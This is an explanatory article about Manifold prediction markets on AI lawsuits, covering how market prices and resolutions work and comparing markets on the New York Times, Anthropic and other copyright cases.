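# Manifold's prediction markets on AI lawsuits and copyright cases

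## How a Manifold market on a lawsuit works

Manifold is a prediction market website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. It opened in 2021 and had around 10,000 active users by December 2023. The questions cover politics, sport, technology and the users' own lives. Since the first lawsuits over generative AI, some have covered court cases, such as the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, and suits by authors, artists and programmers against the companies that trained models on their work. Each market shows its price as a probability. If YES is at 70%, the bets so far imply a 70% chance that the market will end in YES, and anyone who disagrees can move the price by betting.

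Users bet in mana (Ṁ), the site's play money. According to a copy of Manifold's FAQ from 18 April 2026, everyone starts with Ṁ1,000 and can buy more, but nobody can turn mana into cash. Until spring 2024, users could convert Ṁ100 into a $1 donation to charity. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut that rate tenfold, users rushed to donate at the old rate, so at least some of them were trading for more than prestige. The number of donations to one popular fund rose more than a hundredfold within a week, according to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025).

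For about five months the site also had a cash version. On 18 September 2024 Manifold announced "sweepstakes" markets, which ran beside the mana markets on selected questions and used a second currency, sweepcash, worth about a dollar a unit. On 13 February 2025 it announced the end of the sweepstakes markets, while the mana markets continued. Only sweepstakes markets closing before 3 March stayed open, and users had until 28 March to cash out. In an update to investors, Manifold's chief executive wrote that usage had fallen short of expectations, the second currency had made the site confusing, and looser US regulation now favoured rivals such as Kalshi.

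### How a bet moves the price

A bet buys YES or NO shares. Resolving a market means declaring its result and paying holders Ṁ1 for each winning share; losing shares pay nothing. A bet goes first to any limit orders, which are standing offers from other users to trade at a stated price. Any remainder goes to an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and will always trade.

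The market maker sets its price by keeping one quantity constant. Manifold's documentation for programmers, in a copy of 30 October 2025, gives the rule for yes/no markets as

y^p · n^(1−p) = k

where y and n are the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool, p is a weight between 0 and 1, and k is the constant. The price of YES is pn / (pn + (1−p)y). In a market that opens at 50%, p is 0.5, the rule reduces to keeping y × n fixed, and the price is simply n / (n + y).

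If such a pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares and a user bets Ṁ10 on YES, the market maker turns the Ṁ10 into 10 YES shares and 10 NO shares, ignoring fees. The pool briefly holds 110 of each. The product must return to 100 × 100 = 10,000, so the pool keeps its 110 NO shares and 10,000 / 110 ≈ 90.9 YES shares, and the user receives the other 19.1 YES shares. The new price is 110 / (110 + 90.9), or about 54.8%. The user has paid roughly Ṁ0.52 a share, between the old and new prices, and will gain about Ṁ9 if the answer turns out to be YES.

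If the pool were ten times larger, the same Ṁ10 would buy 19.9 shares and move the price only to about 50.5%. Moving it to 55% would take about Ṁ106.

### Traders, liquidity and volume

Near the title, a market page shows the number of traders, the liquidity (mana deposited in the pool) and the volume (the total mana traded). Liquidity determines how far one bet can shift the price. High volume can come from many traders or from two people repeatedly betting against each other.

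Manifold argues on its calibration page that wrong prices get corrected because traders can profit by betting against them. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. In each market, they randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5, or leave it alone. They excluded any market that would have cost more than Ṁ200 to move, which was $2 at the purchase rate of the time. Their bets opened a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets. Other traders closed it slowly and only in part, leaving about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. Markets with more traders than the median reversed 33% of the shock in a week, while the rest reversed 17%. A $2 bet can therefore distort the price of a thinly traded market for months, and lawsuit markets often go months with little trading.

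### Three formats, and the Anthropic market

The simplest format is the yes/no market, such as Manifold's *Will the New York Times (NYT) achieve a favorable outcome*, which has a single price and a written definition of "favorable". A single-winner market lists several answers, and the creator expects one of them to win, so the prices should add up to 100% and a bet on one answer lowers the prices of the others. In an independent-answer market, each answer resolves YES or NO separately, so any number can be true and the prices don't have to add up to 100%.

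Manifold's *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?* uses the independent-answer format. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to let the government use them for lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of the US population. In March 2026 the Department of Defense, or Department of War, designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, as Parloff (2026) recounts. A copy of the market from 7 March shows 566 traders and 20 answers, all open, with prices that add up to 745%. "Anthropic files a lawsuit against the federal government" stood at 93%. An injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) against the designation stood at 77%, and an injunction against the Department of War stood at 74%. The price for an injunction against the department should be at least as high as the price for one against the designation, because an order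 blocking the department's designation is an order against the department. Only traders can correct such a gap in this format, and three points may have been too small a difference for anyone to bother.

The answers then resolved one at a time. Anthropic filed its suit, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation. *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes her 43-page ruling. By 19 April Manifold showed the lawsuit answer and both injunction answers as resolved YES, with 588 traders, Ṁ35,000 of liquidity and Ṁ360,000 of volume.

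Another answer, "The supply chain risk designation is officially issued", went less smoothly. For a YES, the user who added it required the government to put Anthropic on its list of excluded contractors, or to publish a rule, contract clause or procurement memo requiring contractors to stop using the company. Press releases did not count. The price was 95% on 7 March and 69% on 19 April, by which time a judge had blocked the designation. One user asked why there would be an injunction against something the government had not issued. The reply was that there was "a good argument" for YES, since Anthropic had received some sort of legal paperwork, but that nothing yet legally barred contractors from using Anthropic, and that the market's creator would decide. By then, the price reflected how traders expected the creator to interpret the criteria more than what they expected the Pentagon to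 do.

On 7 March, a smaller market on the same dispute, *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?*, listed the answer "Anthropic is designated as a supply chain risk" as resolved YES. By 25 March the answer was open again at 97%, so somebody had apparently undone the resolution.

Deadlines also caused a problem. The larger market's remaining answers were to resolve on 1 July unless their terms stated otherwise, but one of them, at 74% on 19 April, required the injunction to survive for six months from 26 March, which runs to late September. No copy of the market from after the deadline has turned up, so it is not known how the open answers resolved. Lin heard arguments in the suit on 30 July. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in late August.

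All these figures are probabilities from saved copies of Manifold pages, and each applies only to the date of its copy. The date also needs checking. One copy of the larger market is labelled 17 June 2026 but shows both injunction answers as open, although neither was still open by 19 April.

### Who decides the result

A market's creator, the user who wrote its question and rules, normally decides the result. Manifold lets creators use their own judgment, and its moderators overturn a result only in exceptional circumstances, such as abuse or a plain mistake. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* asks creators to clarify vague criteria and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets.

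Manifold does not ask market creators to refrain from betting on their own markets. Its guidance treats a creator's trading as a problem mainly when only the creator or close friends could know the result, as with "Will I eat pizza tonight?" Court rulings are public, so a promise not to trade on a lawsuit market is voluntary. In the Anthropic market, one user explained how an answer about OpenAI's contract would resolve and promised not to bet on it "to avoid bias". The user who wrote the "officially issued" answer reserved the right to trade on it. A person who holds shares and also interprets the rules has a reason to favor one reading over another, though this does not prove bad faith.

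A market can also end without a winner. An N/A resolution cancels the market, or one of its answers, and returns traders' mana. Anyone who had already sold at a profit has to return the profit, which can leave them with a negative balance. In 2022 creators could resolve markets N/A themselves, according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*. By April 2026 Manifold had restricted this to moderators and staff. They may use it when a creator has disappeared and left vague criteria behind, which is a real possibility for a question about a suit that lasts four years. Creators can still resolve a yes/no market to a percentage. At 30%, each YES share pays Ṁ0.30 and each NO share pays Ṁ0.70.

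Some market creators let an outsider decide the outcome. At the end of 2023, Rob Toews, a venture capitalist who writes for Forbes, predicted that in 2024 at least one US court would find that generative AI models trained on the internet violate copyright. He wrote that the result would depend on fair use, the US rule that permits some copying of protected works without a licence. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took and the harm to the market for the original. Fair use is a defence, so a plaintiff can prove the copying and still lose.

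The creator of Manifold's *U.S. court rule that generative AI models trained on the internet* promised to resolve it according to Toews's own end-of-year review, and said that betting was therefore fair because the creator had "no power over the resolution". This removed the creator's conflict of interest but introduced another, because Toews was grading Toews's own prediction. It also meant that the price measured how likely traders thought Toews was to count the prediction as correct, rather than how likely they thought the ruling was. On 3 January 2025 the market had 49 traders and stood at 54%, although no US court had yet decided whether training a generative model is fair use. Toews had already published the review, *How Accurate Were Our 2024 AI Predictions?* (2024). Either the traders were guessing how generously Toews would grade the prediction, or they had stopped following the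 market. How the market resolved is not known.

### Where in a lawsuit a market can end

"Win" is an imprecise description of what happens in a US civil suit. After the plaintiff files a complaint, the defendant usually moves for dismissal, arguing that the law offers no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. A judge can dismiss some claims and keep others, and often lets the plaintiff rewrite the weak ones. The plaintiff can also withdraw the suit, which is called a voluntary dismissal. A court may also grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until it decides the case, like the one Anthropic obtained in March 2026.

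Claims that survive go on to discovery, in which the sides exchange documents and question witnesses. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that the important facts are not in dispute. If the judge refuses, the case goes to trial, where a jury typically gives a verdict. The judge may cut the damages or set the verdict aside before entering judgment, the court's formal and binding decision. The loser can appeal, and an appeals court can reverse the result or send the case back to the lower court.

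A settlement, an agreement that ends the suit without a court deciding who was right, can come at any of these points. Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* recounts how this happened in Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit brought by book authors. In June 2025 the judge ruled on summary judgment that training the model was fair use, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion over its downloading of pirated copies. Whether a bet that "Anthropic wins" was correct would have depended on the market's exact rules. A creator who writes "wins the case" without naming a stage has to choose among all these events later, usually when people already hold shares.

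### How accurate Manifold is in general

A set of forecasts is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the events given a 60% chance happen. Manifold's *Calibration* page describes how the site checks this. Every hour, a program samples 2% of all past trades on resolved yes/no questions with at least 15 traders. It averages the price before and after each trade, groups trades with similar prices, and compares each group's prices with the share that resolved YES. A copy of the page from 7 March 2026 shows a sample of 91,000 trades and a Brier score of 0.173. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with YES as 1 and NO as 0. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

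Manifold's forecasts look well calibrated in aggregate. Using Manifold's data from November 2023, Rasooly and Rozzi observe that markets priced near 40% had resolved YES about 40% of the time. Manifold used to advertise at the foot of its market pages that its forecasts were "on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability". That claim can only describe groups of markets, since nobody can observe the true probability of a single event.

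*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 analysis by a forum user who shared the code under the name Expertium, found that prices were on average about 8 points too high three days after a market opened, about 6 points too high at its midpoint, and 1 point too high three days before it resolved. The analysis measures skill as 1 − Brier / (b(1 − b)), where b is the share of markets in a group that resolved YES. A score of 0 means that prices were no more accurate than using b as the forecast for every market. The 630 markets tagged "law-order" scored 0.12 early, 0.32 at the midpoint and 0.61 near the end. For markets that took about a year to resolve, the early price held almost no information beyond the base rate.

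These numbers may be unreliable because Expertium excluded markets based on their final lifespan and number of traders, which nobody could have known when the early prices were set. After a commenter pointed this out, Expertium agreed and said the post would come down for reworking. The direction of the finding is still plausible, and it matters a good deal for lawsuits, where people want the early price.

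Manifold's own average accuracy isn't enough to show how accurate its lawsuit markets are. The average is calculated over trades, so a bet placed the day before a verdict counts as much as one placed two years earlier, when the outcome was much harder to guess. It also combines lawsuits with elections, football and cryptocurrency, and it excludes slow cases until they end.

There are too few lawsuit markets to check their calibration separately. Suppose ten independent markets each stand at 70% and seven resolve YES. That looks like perfect calibration, but if the true chance were 50% in each market, seven or more would still resolve YES about 17% of the time. Lawsuit markets are also not independent. Several follow the same New York Times case, so one ruling can make all of them look right or all of them look wrong.

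## The New York Times case: how the definition of winning changes the price

On 27 December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan. It alleged that the companies had trained chatbots on millions of its articles without permission, and that the chatbots now competed with it as a source of information. Fortune (2023) reported that the complaint also accused Microsoft of copying articles verbatim for its Bing search engine. The Times spoke of "billions of dollars" in damages but named no exact sum.

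Manifold users created at least ten markets on the suit. On 30 October 2025, four of them, all apparently about whether the Times would win, stood at 29%, 50%, 59% and 78%.

### The suit from 2023 to late 2026

In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued in part that the Times had paid someone to exploit a bug in ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. The Times answered that it had only typed in the opening words of its own articles. On 26 March 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go forward, which Michigan Public's *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025) called a victory for the newspaper.

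Stein's written opinion followed on 4 April, and IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* goes through it claim by claim. The Times kept its claim of direct infringement, including for copying more than three years before the suit. OpenAI argued that the statute of limitations had run out on that older copying, but had not shown that the Times knew or should have known of it before 27 December 2020. The Times also kept its claim of contributory infringement, which alleges that the companies helped their users infringe. Its unfair competition claim was dismissed with prejudice, so it cannot bring that claim again. Its claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids stripping copyright information from a work, were dismissed without prejudice.

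In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI describes the same opinion as narrowing the case. Both descriptions are fair, so a market creator has to define what counts as a win.

*US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (Whitford, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Stein refused to let the Times and a group of regional newspapers allege deeper involvement by Microsoft in OpenAI's training. *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (Axios, 2026) reports that all three parties filed for summary judgment on 4 September, a day after the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. OpenAI relied on two California decisions that found training to be fair use. The Times replied that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that AI output competed with their work, and that a New York court should instead follow the Supreme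 Court and its own appeals court. The Axios article expected a ruling in the "coming months" and a possible trial in 2027.

The news publishers filed a 76-page opposition on 23 October, which PayAuthors summarises in *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). On 2 November the parties were still waiting for Stein's ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). So almost three years after the complaint, no court had decided whether OpenAI infringed anything.

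### Five definitions of a win

The user Soli wrote the market with the highest price. It resolves YES if the Times wins a ruling on any major claim, gets a settlement that brings it money or other concessions, or obtains an order that makes the companies stop using its articles or destroy training data. An ambiguous or partial outcome resolves NO. Interim rulings don't count, so the April 2025 opinion did not resolve the market. The price barely moved for a year. Manifold showed 77% on 27 April 2025, 78% in July and November, and 79% on 19 April 2026.

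Avi Schwartz made settlement a separate answer in Manifold's *New York Times vs. OpenAI*, a single-winner market with 406 traders. On 12 July 2025, a Times win stood at 25%, an OpenAI win at 20%, a settlement at 32% and "Other" at 23%. The Times needs to win on only one count for the market to resolve in its favor, and appeals don't affect the resolution.

Manifold's *Will the New York Times win a case against OpenAI/Microsoft*, by the user maxhumber, adds a deadline. Before the end of 2025, either a court had to declare the Times the winner or the companies had to concede by settling or publicly admitting liability. *Will the NYT get at least one billion dollars from Microsoft/OpenAI*, by the user Joshua, required a judgment or settlement of at least a billion dollars before 2026. An undisclosed payment would count only if reliable reports put it in that range. Joshua also promised not to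 trade.

The market at 59%, Manifold's *Will The New York Times win its copyright infringement suit against OpenAI*, has no rules of its own. Its description contains only a link to a news story and a sentence about the complaint. A trader asked whether a settlement without an admission of infringement would count as a win or a loss, and nobody answered.

| Creator or market | Does a settlement count? | Deadline in the rules | Stored price for YES or a Times win |
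|---|---|---|---|
| Soli | Yes, if the concessions are clear and substantial | None | 78% (30 October 2025) |
| No-rules market | Not stated | None | 59% (30 October 2025) |
| maxhumber | Yes, if the companies concede | End of 2025 | 29% (30 October 2025) |
| Schwartz | No, it is a separate answer | None | 25% (12 July 2025) |
| Joshua | Yes, if it reaches $1 billion | Before 2026 | 4% (30 October 2025) |

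### How much of the spread the rules explain

Settlement explains most of the gap between Soli's 78% and Schwartz's 25%. In Schwartz's market, a Times win and a settlement together were priced at 57%. Another 23% was on "Other", though it is unclear what belongs there besides a voluntary dismissal, since a mixed ruling counts as a Times win under the "any count" rule. If traders had spread that 23% proportionally over the other three outcomes, a Times win or a settlement would come to 74%, close to Soli's price, so the two groups of traders probably didn't disagree much about the case.

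The 59% is consistent with traders not knowing whether a settlement counts as a win. The price should be near Soli's if it does and far lower if it doesn't. The 59% therefore can't be used to work out what those traders thought of the Times's legal arguments.

The deadline probably explains why maxhumber's market was lower, at 29%. Soli's and maxhumber's markets both count a settlement toward YES, and the main difference is that maxhumber's had only two months left on 30 October 2025. Even 29% seems high, because the parties wouldn't file for summary judgment for another ten months, so a YES realistically needed a sudden settlement. A NO share cost about Ṁ0.71 and would pay Ṁ1 at the turn of the year if the market resolved NO, a return of 41% in two months. Nobody had bothered to push the price lower in a market with 48 traders and a total volume under Ṁ2,000.

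The stored copy of maxhumber's own page shows 46%, not 29%. That copy is undated, but its other prices show that it comes from a different time. It lists Soli's market at 77% and a separate market on whether the case will reach the Supreme Court at 52%, while the October page lists them at 78% and 30%. The copy is probably older, because Soli's price was 77% in April 2025 and a deadline should make maxhumber's price fall over time. Either way, 46% and 29% are prices of the same market at different times, so they shouldn't be averaged or treated as conflicting estimates.

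The remaining price, 50%, is for *Will The New York Times Win A Lawsuit Against OpenAI & Microsoft?* The undated copy has the same market at 60%. Soli's price moved by only one point, so the ten-point move here looks more like a bet or two in a small pool than a new view of the lawsuit. In an experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi found that shocks of five points could linger in Manifold markets for two months, so differences of this size between small markets don't need a legal explanation.

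The thinnest market is Manifold's *Will the New York Times v. OpenAI suit cause a setback* for AI safety, which had four traders and Ṁ121 of volume on 12 July 2025. It resolves YES only if the Times wins or settles, the result forces OpenAI to delete or degrade its models, and an open source model then takes the worldwide lead within six months of the last appeal. It was listed at 16% in both July and October. That is high for three successive conditions, but four traders are too few for the price to mean much as a forecast.

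### Mowshowitz's nineteen answers

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, listed separate outcomes instead of choosing a single definition of winning. His Manifold market, *Which of these outcomes of the NYT vs. OpenAI lawsuit will occur?*, has 19 independent answers, covering settlements and damages of various sizes, the Supreme Court, the deletion of GPT-4 and the date by which everything is over. It had 211 traders on 15 December 2025.

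One user pointed out that "verdict" in the market's wording technically means a jury's decision after a trial, so a summary judgment would not be one, and the Supreme Court never gives one. Mowshowitz agreed and added that "verdict" means the court's final decision, including a summary judgment or a dismissal with prejudice. The case is now waiting for summary judgment, so without this clarification OpenAI could win the whole suit in Stein's ruling and the answer "OpenAI wins via an outright verdict" would still resolve NO.

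Even with the clarification, traders could argue about whether a settlement came "before a verdict" if Stein decides some claims, sends others to trial, and the parties then settle. Under another clarification, licensing fees and the expected value of royalties on existing models count, but payments for future models do not. Mowshowitz might have to estimate how much of a licensing deal counts before deciding whether it passes $10 million.

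On 15 December the three main endings had sensible prices: 44% for a settlement before a verdict, 40% for damages of at least $1 for the Times, and 17% for an outright OpenAI win. These add up to 101%, although prices in an independent-answer market don't have to total 100%. The first two add up to 84%, which is close to Soli's 78% after allowing for Soli's rule that ambiguous results resolve NO. The 28% price for the case appearing before the Supreme Court was also close to the 30% in the separate market on that question.

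The prices for larger awards look worse. Damages of at least $10 million stood at 13%, at least $100 million at 12%, and at least $1 billion at 5%. The differences between successive prices imply a 27% chance of an award below $10 million, 1% for one between $10 million and $100 million, and 7% for one between $100 million and $1 billion. That distribution is possible, but it is hard to think of a reason to believe it.

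### An impossible pair of prices

The settlement answers are priced even worse. "The case settles for more than $10 million before a verdict is reached" stood at 53%, and "The case settles before a verdict is reached" at 44%. Every settlement above $10 million is a settlement, so the first outcome can't be more likely than the second, and a trader could profit from the gap without knowing anything about copyright.

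The trader buys one YES share in "settles" for Ṁ0.44 and one NO share in "settles for more than $10 million" for Ṁ0.47. The pair costs Ṁ0.91.

| What happens | YES on "settles" | NO on "settles for more than $10 million" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No settlement before a verdict | Ṁ0 | Ṁ1 | Ṁ1 |
| Settlement of $10 million or less | Ṁ1 | Ṁ1 | Ṁ2 |
| Settlement above $10 million | Ṁ1 | Ṁ0 | Ṁ1 |

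If Mowshowitz resolves the two answers consistently, the pair pays at least Ṁ1 whatever happens, so the trader gains at least Ṁ0.09, or about 10%. Yet Manifold had shown the same two prices five months earlier, on 12 July.

One reason is that the market is scheduled to close in 2029. A 10% gain between July 2025 and some point in 2029 works out to 2% to 3% a year, and a trader who wants the mana back sooner has to hope that someone else closes the gap.

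The pools are also small. In July the market had Ṁ9,800 of liquidity, or roughly Ṁ500 for each of the 19 answers if it was spread evenly. Under the pricing rule for such pools, the two prices would meet at about 48.5% after the trader had spent roughly Ṁ90. The total guaranteed profit would be about Ṁ4, so it isn't surprising that nobody tied up mana for years to earn it.

The same page also offered much better bets. In July, "fully resolved by the end of 2025", appeals included, stood at 68%, so a NO share cost Ṁ0.32 and would pay Ṁ1 within six months. By 15 December, traders had pushed that answer down to 5%, and "fully resolved by the end of 2026" from 81% to 35%. Traders were clearly still active in this market, but they corrected the answers that offered large, quick returns and left the settlement prices alone.

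Traders also left these prices unchanged through real news. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors came between the two copies, but the price for a Times settlement above $100 million was 14% in both. It is therefore hard to read any of the unmoved prices as a view of the case in December 2025, since they are older views that nobody had updated by trading.

A trader pointed out a mismatch between the two markets in a comment on Soli's market that was about a year old in Manifold's copy of 27 April 2025. Mowshowitz's market implied a 93% chance of either a settlement of $10 million or more or an award of at least $1. Nearly any such result would satisfy Soli's definition, but Soli's market had been at 83%, so the trader bought YES there. The trader called betting down the prices on Mowshowitz's side "hard", and stopped buying on Soli's market "at my personal limit for arbing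 this one up", inviting others to continue.

The 93% is exactly the sum of the 53% and the 40% that Mowshowitz's market still showed in 2025, so the impossible price may well date from early 2024. The trader may also have been trying to profit from a mispricing that didn't exist. With 44% in place of 53%, the sum is 84%, which would make Soli's 83% about right. In that case, a wrong price in a large market led the trader to push a smaller market away from a good price, until the trader no longer wanted to bet more. Soli's price later fell back below 80%.

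### The end-of-2025 deadlines

No copy of maxhumber's or Joshua's market from after the deadline has turned up, so their results are unknown. Under their rules, both should have resolved NO, because the Times had won no judgment by 31 December 2025 and was still arguing against OpenAI and Microsoft in court in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz's answer about a full resolution by the end of 2025 should have resolved NO for the same reason, but its result is also unknown.

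It may not have happened promptly. Mowshowitz's answer "fully resolved by the end of 2024" became false on 1 January 2025, but it was still open at 34% on 12 July and at 1.9% on 15 December. Mowshowitz promises in the rules not to resolve an answer early until the result is more than 99% certain, but this one was nearly a year late. The creator's slowness gives a trader considering the settlement arbitrage another reason to expect a long wait.

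### Kalshi and Metaculus on the same suit

Kalshi is a US exchange where people trade such contracts for dollars. Its contract *New York Times wins OpenAI lawsuit?* resolves to Yes only if the federal court in Manhattan finds OpenAI liable for copyright infringement or on any other count the Times alleges. A settlement without such a finding doesn't count. The contract is therefore much closer to Schwartz's "Times wins" answer than to Soli's market, and its price should be well below Soli's.

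It was, at first. A YES cost about 34 cents around March 2025, where the price chart on Kalshi's page ends. In late April 2026 Gallagher, writing for Kalshi's own news site, reported 70.5%. The contract stood at 57% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will The New York Times win its lawsuit against OpenAI?* (2026), and at 61% on 8 June in Solflare's *New York Times wins OpenAI lawsuit?*

The 70.5% is hard to reconcile with Manifold. Soli's market was at 79% that same month with settlements included, which would leave less than ten points for all the ways the Times could come out ahead without a finding of liability. Real money doesn't guarantee an accurate price here, since hardly anyone was trading. ClearMarket counted about $30,400 of volume since the contract opened and $13 in the previous 24 hours. Kalshi's page had already shown $29,186 when the price was 34 cents. If the two pages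 count volume the same way, only about $1,200 of trading moved the price from 34% to 70.5% and back down to 57%.

Metaculus is a forecasting site that combines probabilities stated by its users instead of taking bets. Like Schwartz, Metaculus separates settlement from victory in its question *What will be the outcome of the New York Times' copyright lawsuit*. An undated copy of the question, with 32 forecasters, puts the probability of a settlement at 51.4%, a win for OpenAI and Microsoft at 26.6%, and a Times win at 15%. Two thirds of that 15% is for awards of $50 million or more.

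| Forecast | Settlement | Times wins | OpenAI wins | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, 12 July 2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Mowshowitz, 15 December 2025 | 44% | 40% | 17% | no such answer |
| Metaculus, undated | 51.4% | 15% | 26.6% | 5% |

All three have settlement as the most likely outcome. Their prices differ most on a Times victory in court, ranging from 15% to 40%, and Kalshi's traders later priced it far above that range. Some of the range comes from the wording, since Mowshowitz requires damages while Schwartz requires only one successful count. But the stricter requirement should make Mowshowitz's price lower than Schwartz's, and it is 15 points higher.

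A narrower question avoids most of these problems. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists a real-money market on whether OpenAI and the Times would announce a settlement by 31 December 2024. The market drew 505 traders, more than any Manifold market on the suit whose trader count is known. Its rule leaves little to interpret, but it doesn't cover anything a court might do.

Stein's summary judgment ruling could cause the remaining markets to resolve at different times. If Stein finds OpenAI liable on a single count and leaves damages for a trial, Kalshi's contract resolves YES at once, while Mowshowitz's answer about damages has to wait for an award. Soli has to decide whether the ruling is a win on a major claim, which would resolve the market YES, or an interim ruling, which would leave it open.

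## Authors, artists and programmers: what happens to a market when a case settles or is dismissed

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion, yet a Manifold market on whether a court would order it to pay at least $1 billion was on course to resolve NO, because the market's creator had decided that a settlement would not count. Other users who created markets on suits by authors, artists and programmers chose different rules, so a settlement could resolve their markets YES, NO or N/A.

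### The Anthropic settlement

Bartz v. Anthropic was partly about how the company had obtained its books. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) recounts that in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use, as was scanning printed books Anthropic had bought. He rejected the fair use defence for millions of books the company had downloaded from two pirate libraries and kept in a central collection. In July he certified a class action, so a single trial could decide the damages for a very large number of books.

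The user Charles Foster created Manifold's *Will Anthropic be ordered to pay $1B+ in damages* that summer. The market resolves YES if a court awards the authors at least $1 billion in damages, even if a later ruling reduces or overturns the award. It resolves NO if the case ends, "including by settlement", without such an order. For context, Foster linked to Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit*, which argued that damages would likely exceed a billion dollars and could bankrupt the company. On 25 July, Foster promised not to trade.

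Even a win for the authors at trial would not have guaranteed a YES. Copyright law sets damages per work, normally from $750 to $150,000. For the 482,460 works that the settlement eventually covered, the minimum comes to about $362 million, and an award of $1 billion would have required about $2,070 per work. For a YES, the case had to reach a verdict, the authors had to win, and the jury had to award well above the minimum. The market stood at 22% at some point before the settlement, and that was an estimate of the chance that all three would happen, not of the chance that Anthropic would end up paying a billion dollars.

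The parties announced a settlement in late August. On 5 September, Nolan (2025) reported the amount, around $3,000 a book, in *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case*. "Settlement of over $1B resolves No?" one trader asked, and Foster confirmed that it did. Another trader had expected a smaller sum. A third thought some market should have resolved YES on the news and asked whether there was one.

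Another site, Good Judgment Open, collects probabilities from its users instead of bets. It asked them whether the parties in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* would announce a settlement of all the piracy claims before 1 December 2025. The result did not depend on court approval, and the question closed YES on 26 August. The 11 forecasters had put the chance at 25%, so the settlement surprised them too.

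Court approval did matter to Foster, who expected to resolve the market at or after a hearing on 8 September. Alsup spent most of that hearing criticising the settlement, then scheduled another for 25 September to see "if I can hold my nose and approve it". The settlement had preliminary approval by 26 September, according to *Anthropic settles copyright suit for $1.5B* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright suits. But Foster's market was still open on 13 October, at 3% with 55 traders. Foster did not make clear in the comments whether preliminary approval was enough to resolve it.

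### Whether approving a settlement counts as an order to pay

Final approval took until 20 July 2026, when Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, granted it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) binds both sides to the settlement, enters final judgment on its terms and dismisses the suit with prejudice.

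Foster had promised a NO if the case settled "without a >= $1B court order". A YES holder could have argued that there was such an order, because a judge had signed one binding Anthropic to an agreement under which it pays $1.5 billion, and the court kept the power to enforce it.

The argument is weak because Martínez-Olguín approved a sum that the parties had negotiated, rather than awarding damages. Every class action settlement needs a judge's approval, so if approval counted as an order to pay, a class settlement above $1 billion could never produce the NO that Foster's rules provide for. The market should therefore have resolved NO after 20 July. No copy of the market from after October 2025 has been found, so it is not known when or how it resolved, or whether any trader argued that the approval was an order to pay.

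Foster could reasonably have waited even longer. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in 2027, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms have appealed their exclusion from the lawyers' fees. Neither should change the result, since the market depends on how the case ended, not when the money arrives.

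Manifold had at least one more market on the class action. It would resolve YES only if a US court found Anthropic liable for infringement by 31 December 2026. An undated listing on Outerweb, a site that links related web pages, shows it as resolved NO. Traders who had bet on YES lost, even though the authors received a $1.5 billion settlement.

### Five other rules for settlements

In Andersen v. Stability AI, visual artists sued the companies behind several image generators. The Manifold market *Will Sarah Anderson et al prove Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt violated*, created by the user Imuli, covers only their first claim, direct copyright infringement. The market resolves N/A if the suit settles or the court dismisses it for procedural reasons. On 17 December 2025, the market stood at 18% and had 44 traders.

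The traders argued about the law in some detail, though being right about it earns them nothing if the companies settle. One called the case "basically impossible to win", because the training dataset holds links to images, not the images themselves, and because a model learns from a picture much as a person does. Imuli compared the model to a compiled program, which a machine produces and from which nobody can perfectly reconstruct the source code. Distributing that program without permission still infringes the copyright in the source.

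The page gave a closing date of 15 January, although BakerHostetler's *Andersen v. Stability AI* lists 13 March 2026 as the end of the exchange of evidence. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a chart of pending cases, still included the suit as of 29 August 2026 and showed no settlement or dismissal.

Jeff Kaufman's Manifold market *Will the GitHub Copilot Litigation Succeed?* concerns a suit that programmers brought in 2022 against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a tool that writes code. It resolves YES if the final ruling, after appeals, is that Copilot needs a licence for its training data, or if GitHub withdraws Copilot. It resolves NO if the ruling is that no licence is needed, or if the programmers drop the suit. After a settlement, it resolves YES if Copilot stops operating within six months and NO if it doesn't. The market stood at 12% with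 123 traders on 19 May 2025, and at 10% with 124 traders on 9 May 2026.

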